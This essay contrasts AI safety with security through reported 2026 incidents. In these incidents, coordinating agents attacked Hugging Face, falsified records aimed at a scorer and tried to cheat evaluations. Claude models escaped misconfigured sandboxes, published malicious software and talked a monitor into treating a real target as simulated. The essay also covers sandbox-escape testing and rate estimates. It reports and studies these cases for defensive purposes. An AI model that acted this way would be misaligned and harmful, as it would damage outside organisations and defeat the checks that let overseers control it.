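When an agent breaks into a company's servers to finish its task, its developer has a safety failure, whether safety is distinguished from security by intent or by the direction of harm. Nobody intended the harm, and it fell on outsiders. For the company, the break-in is an ordinary intrusion, and defenses that would have stopped a human attacker would also have stopped the agent.

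### Agents that crossed boundaries in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents on a set of hacking exercises and meant each agent to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined what happened. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

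It usually began with agents that OpenAI had unintentionally given impossible exercises. Within hours these agents had answers that would have passed, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them too. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Hundreds of agents therefore attacked a real company to get around a check that OpenAI had not implemented. The prospect of a check, which designers often hope will discourage cheating, gave these agents something more to search for.

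The agents also did better than independent attempts would have. They divided up the work and shared their results, and some risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a long time. Treating 700 such agents as 700 independent attempts would therefore underestimate what they can do.

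Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Of 533 agents that had been active on the shared message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% soon took part. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done, though all the falsifications the investigators saw were small tests. The falsifications were aimed at the automated scorer, and Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Even so, anyone who uses such records to monitor agents has to include the records' integrity in the trusted base.

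The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of their reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose the period, agreed on the questions with them, and could remove non-public information from the text. Assessing how well OpenAI's safeguards worked was outside their remit, so their account is much better evidence of what the agents did than of why nothing stopped them.

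In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in its own tests. Each involved a hacking exercise built by an outside partner. The model had no internet access according to the instructions, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and it reached a security company's database.

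Anthropic identified two faults. One was biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that its surroundings were real. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep working on the task even when that could do harm. Anthropic found no concealment in these four cases, no cooperation between agents, and no goal beyond the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its target was real, but it continued in most reruns from points in the same transcript.

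Anthropic's counts also show how much a failure rate depends on the denominator. Its first report, in July, found six such runs among 141,006 in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, or one in 23,500. At that rate, an incident becomes more likely than not after about 16,300 runs. That estimate treats the runs as independent, which they hardly are, since four of the six attacked the same organisation in the same exercise. Anthropic later found a seventh run and widened the search to 481 million transcripts of many kinds without finding another case as severe, which gives one in 69 million. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity for such an attack, so the lower rate mainly reflects how rarely the opportunity arose, more than how models behaved when it did.

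AISI deliberately allowed internet access in its separate hacking exercise with Mythos 5. Anthropic notes that this was AISI's standard practice then but no longer is. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that AISI said the model did not escape its sandbox. A proof that the sandbox worked would therefore have been correct but would not have helped, because the sandbox's boundary was in the wrong place.

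Two of these cases fit the calculation with no honest solution, as does a third from AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In that case, AISI had accidentally made an exercise impossible. The model persistently tried to cheat, and even tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure from outside, which set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI thinks the attempt could have succeeded against a less carefully built system.

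METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception. The list is useful for studying how agents fail, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do, because people report the striking cases.

### Rates do not simply rise with capability

AISI used its hacking exercises to test whether more capable models cross boundaries more often. It found no clear trend and concluded that training matters a great deal. Every model tried to cheat in some runs, which AISI defines as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports the rates from 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The differences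 among the three OpenAI models are small enough to be due to chance. AISI treats its rates as lower limits because the AI monitor that counted the attempts may have missed some.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is better than its predecessors at finding software vulnerabilities but less likely to leave its sandbox, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*.

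*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test of this tendency that Anthropic now runs on new models before release. Each scenario gives the model a routine job in a flawed sandbox and places something outside the sandbox that would help with the job. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), puts the totals at 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The instructions may stress urgency, but they never ask the model to leave the sandbox or permit it to use what is outside. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the flawed one to protect real systems.

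Siren separately measures how often a model reaches outside the sandbox, how often it uses what it finds there, and how often it does so without any reasonable claim to permission. By the last and strictest measure, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 25.8% of cases and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models did so in only 0.6% to 1.6% of cases, but they still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32%. These newer models have changed much more in how they use access outside the sandbox than in whether they seek it. The rate of reaching outside is the relevant one for a designer whose guarantee assumes that nothing gets out.

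These results are evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which more capable systems inevitably exploit more gaps. The robot's formula assumes that the bad plan scores best, and training can change what a model treats as a good plan. The low rates need some discounting because a model may recognise a test and behave accordingly. Anthropic is cautious about a replica it built of the Mythos 5 incident, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted this way only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

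### What a low rate is worth

By Siren's strictest measure, misbehaviour fell from 25.8% for Mythos 5 to at most 1.6% for the newest models, a factor of about 16. A company that runs 16 times as many agents would have about as many incidents as before. If one task in a thousand runs in a sandbox with a usable gap, and the model misuses the gap 1.6% of the time, there is one incident in every 62,500 tasks, or 16 a day for a service that runs a million tasks a day. The one in a thousand is only an illustration, since nobody has published how often real sandboxes have such gaps. But the two rates multiply, so a developer who makes gaps ten times rarer and trains the model to misuse them a tenth as often would cut incidents a hundredfold.

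Cheating can become more severe even if its rate stays the same. AISI points out that more capable models may find ways to cheat that are harder to detect and do more damage. For example, a more capable model could breach a server where a weaker one, equally inclined to try, would only have set off an alert.

Training by trial and error is itself a search. It runs a model on tasks many times and strengthens whatever scored well, so a model can enter use with a shortcut already learned. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI has said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, two months before the attack. Anthropic investigated whether biased reasoning arose in the same way. It found instances in training, but the rate did not increase as training went on, and it found no single root cause. Its results suggest that more training on good conduct reduces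 biased reasoning.

### Where the remedies differ

Unlike an attacker, an agent that crosses a boundary to complete its task will often obey an instruction not to. Anthropic added instructions that describe the sandbox and its limits and tell the model to stop and report when it lacks permission. 杨 reports that this cut attempts to reach outside by 68% to 96%, to about 2% or less for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. When Anthropic combined the instructions with a tool for reporting flaws and an automatic check on each action, the strictest measure of misbehaviour fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models. If each model went through 1,700 scenarios once, zero failures would still allow a true rate of up to 0.18% on scenarios of that kind.

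The search calculation also suggests remedies that change which plan scores best, whereas a lock only removes some of the plans. A developer can make sure that every task has an honest solution, or let the agent report that a task has none and stop without losing points. In Anthropic's fourth incident, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders after it had been unable to abandon its exercise.

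A model's own restraint is not dependable enough to replace security controls. When researchers gave Opus 4.7 clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. But Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour when they made it clearer that its target was real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its reasoning also persuaded one of Anthropic's monitors, an AI that reads what a model writes while it works, that the environment was simulated and nothing was at stake.

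Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended, which makes them security failures. It also wants Claude to behave well when every other layer fails, which is a safety requirement. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent more such incidents. They may be right about controls as companies now run them. A guarantee that assumes nothing about the model's behavior covers attackers, injected instructions and overeager agents, but only if every action passes through the monitor, and a single misconfigured connection breaks that condition.

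### The case for two disciplines

Lin and colleagues defend a firm distinction between safety and security because each has its own threats and methods. A car can be safe in ordinary traffic and still be open to hackers, while a medical system can keep its data secure and still give biased advice. A funder or regulator who uses one word for both may fund the wrong kind of work. The two aims also sometimes conflict. For example, publishing how a model works helps people find its faults but also helps attackers.

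Qi and colleagues warn that an organisation preoccupied with strong adversaries may neglect cheap measures that prevent many accidents but that a determined attacker can bypass. For example, suppose a company's agents delete the wrong files by accident 1,000 times a year, and attackers make them do it ten times. A confirmation message that stops 90% of the accidents and no attacks leaves 110 losses, while an expensive defence that stops every attack and no accidents leaves 1,000. But if each attack does as much damage as 500 accidents, the expensive defence prevents more damage. Anyone choosing between them needs separate figures for accidents and attacks, which merging the categories would hide.

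The law may also treat the two differently. Qi and colleagues explain that in the United States, a company that installs no safeguards could be liable for the harm its model causes. If the company follows best practice and a user deliberately defeats the safeguards, the user's act may break the chain of causation between the company and the harm. Neither situation quite fits an agent that breaks into a server to finish its task, since no outsider intervened. A court may soon have to decide such a case. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, calling it a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

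The arguments for treating safety and security as separate disciplines are convincing about expertise, budgets and law, but weaker about proofs. Lin and colleagues sort threats by whether anyone intends them, but the choice of a guarantee depends on whether anything selects for failure. A bound on average effect is appropriate for sensor noise, which involves no selection. A bound calculated from random plans will not hold for an agent that tries thousands of plans and selects among them, even if its purpose is harmless. The worst case for such an agent is still milder in one way than for a human enemy, because the agent uses only the gaps that help with its task, and a designer who understands the task can predict some of them.

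### New names and joint chapters

Organisations have also been changing how they distinguish safety from security, though not always for these reasons. Security was a minor theme in the safety literature in 2023, the year Britain founded its AI Safety Institute. Qi and colleagues found that one major developer's technical report from that year used "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. In February 2025, the British government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Four months later, the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute and called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

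These changes were due at least as much to politics as to any theory about search, so they are weak evidence that the subjects have merged. AISI's later work is better evidence because an institute with "security" in its name used hacking exercises to study unprompted cheating by models, which is a safety topic by Lin and colleagues' definition.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers safety and security in a single chapter, one of three. Companies can follow the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The "Safety and Security" chapter applies to developers of the most advanced models and requires a single assessment covering both loss of control over a model and its misuse for cyberattacks. The chapter still lists safety and security measures under separate commitments, but the security commitments cover insider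 threats, including theft or sabotage by the model itself as well as by employees.
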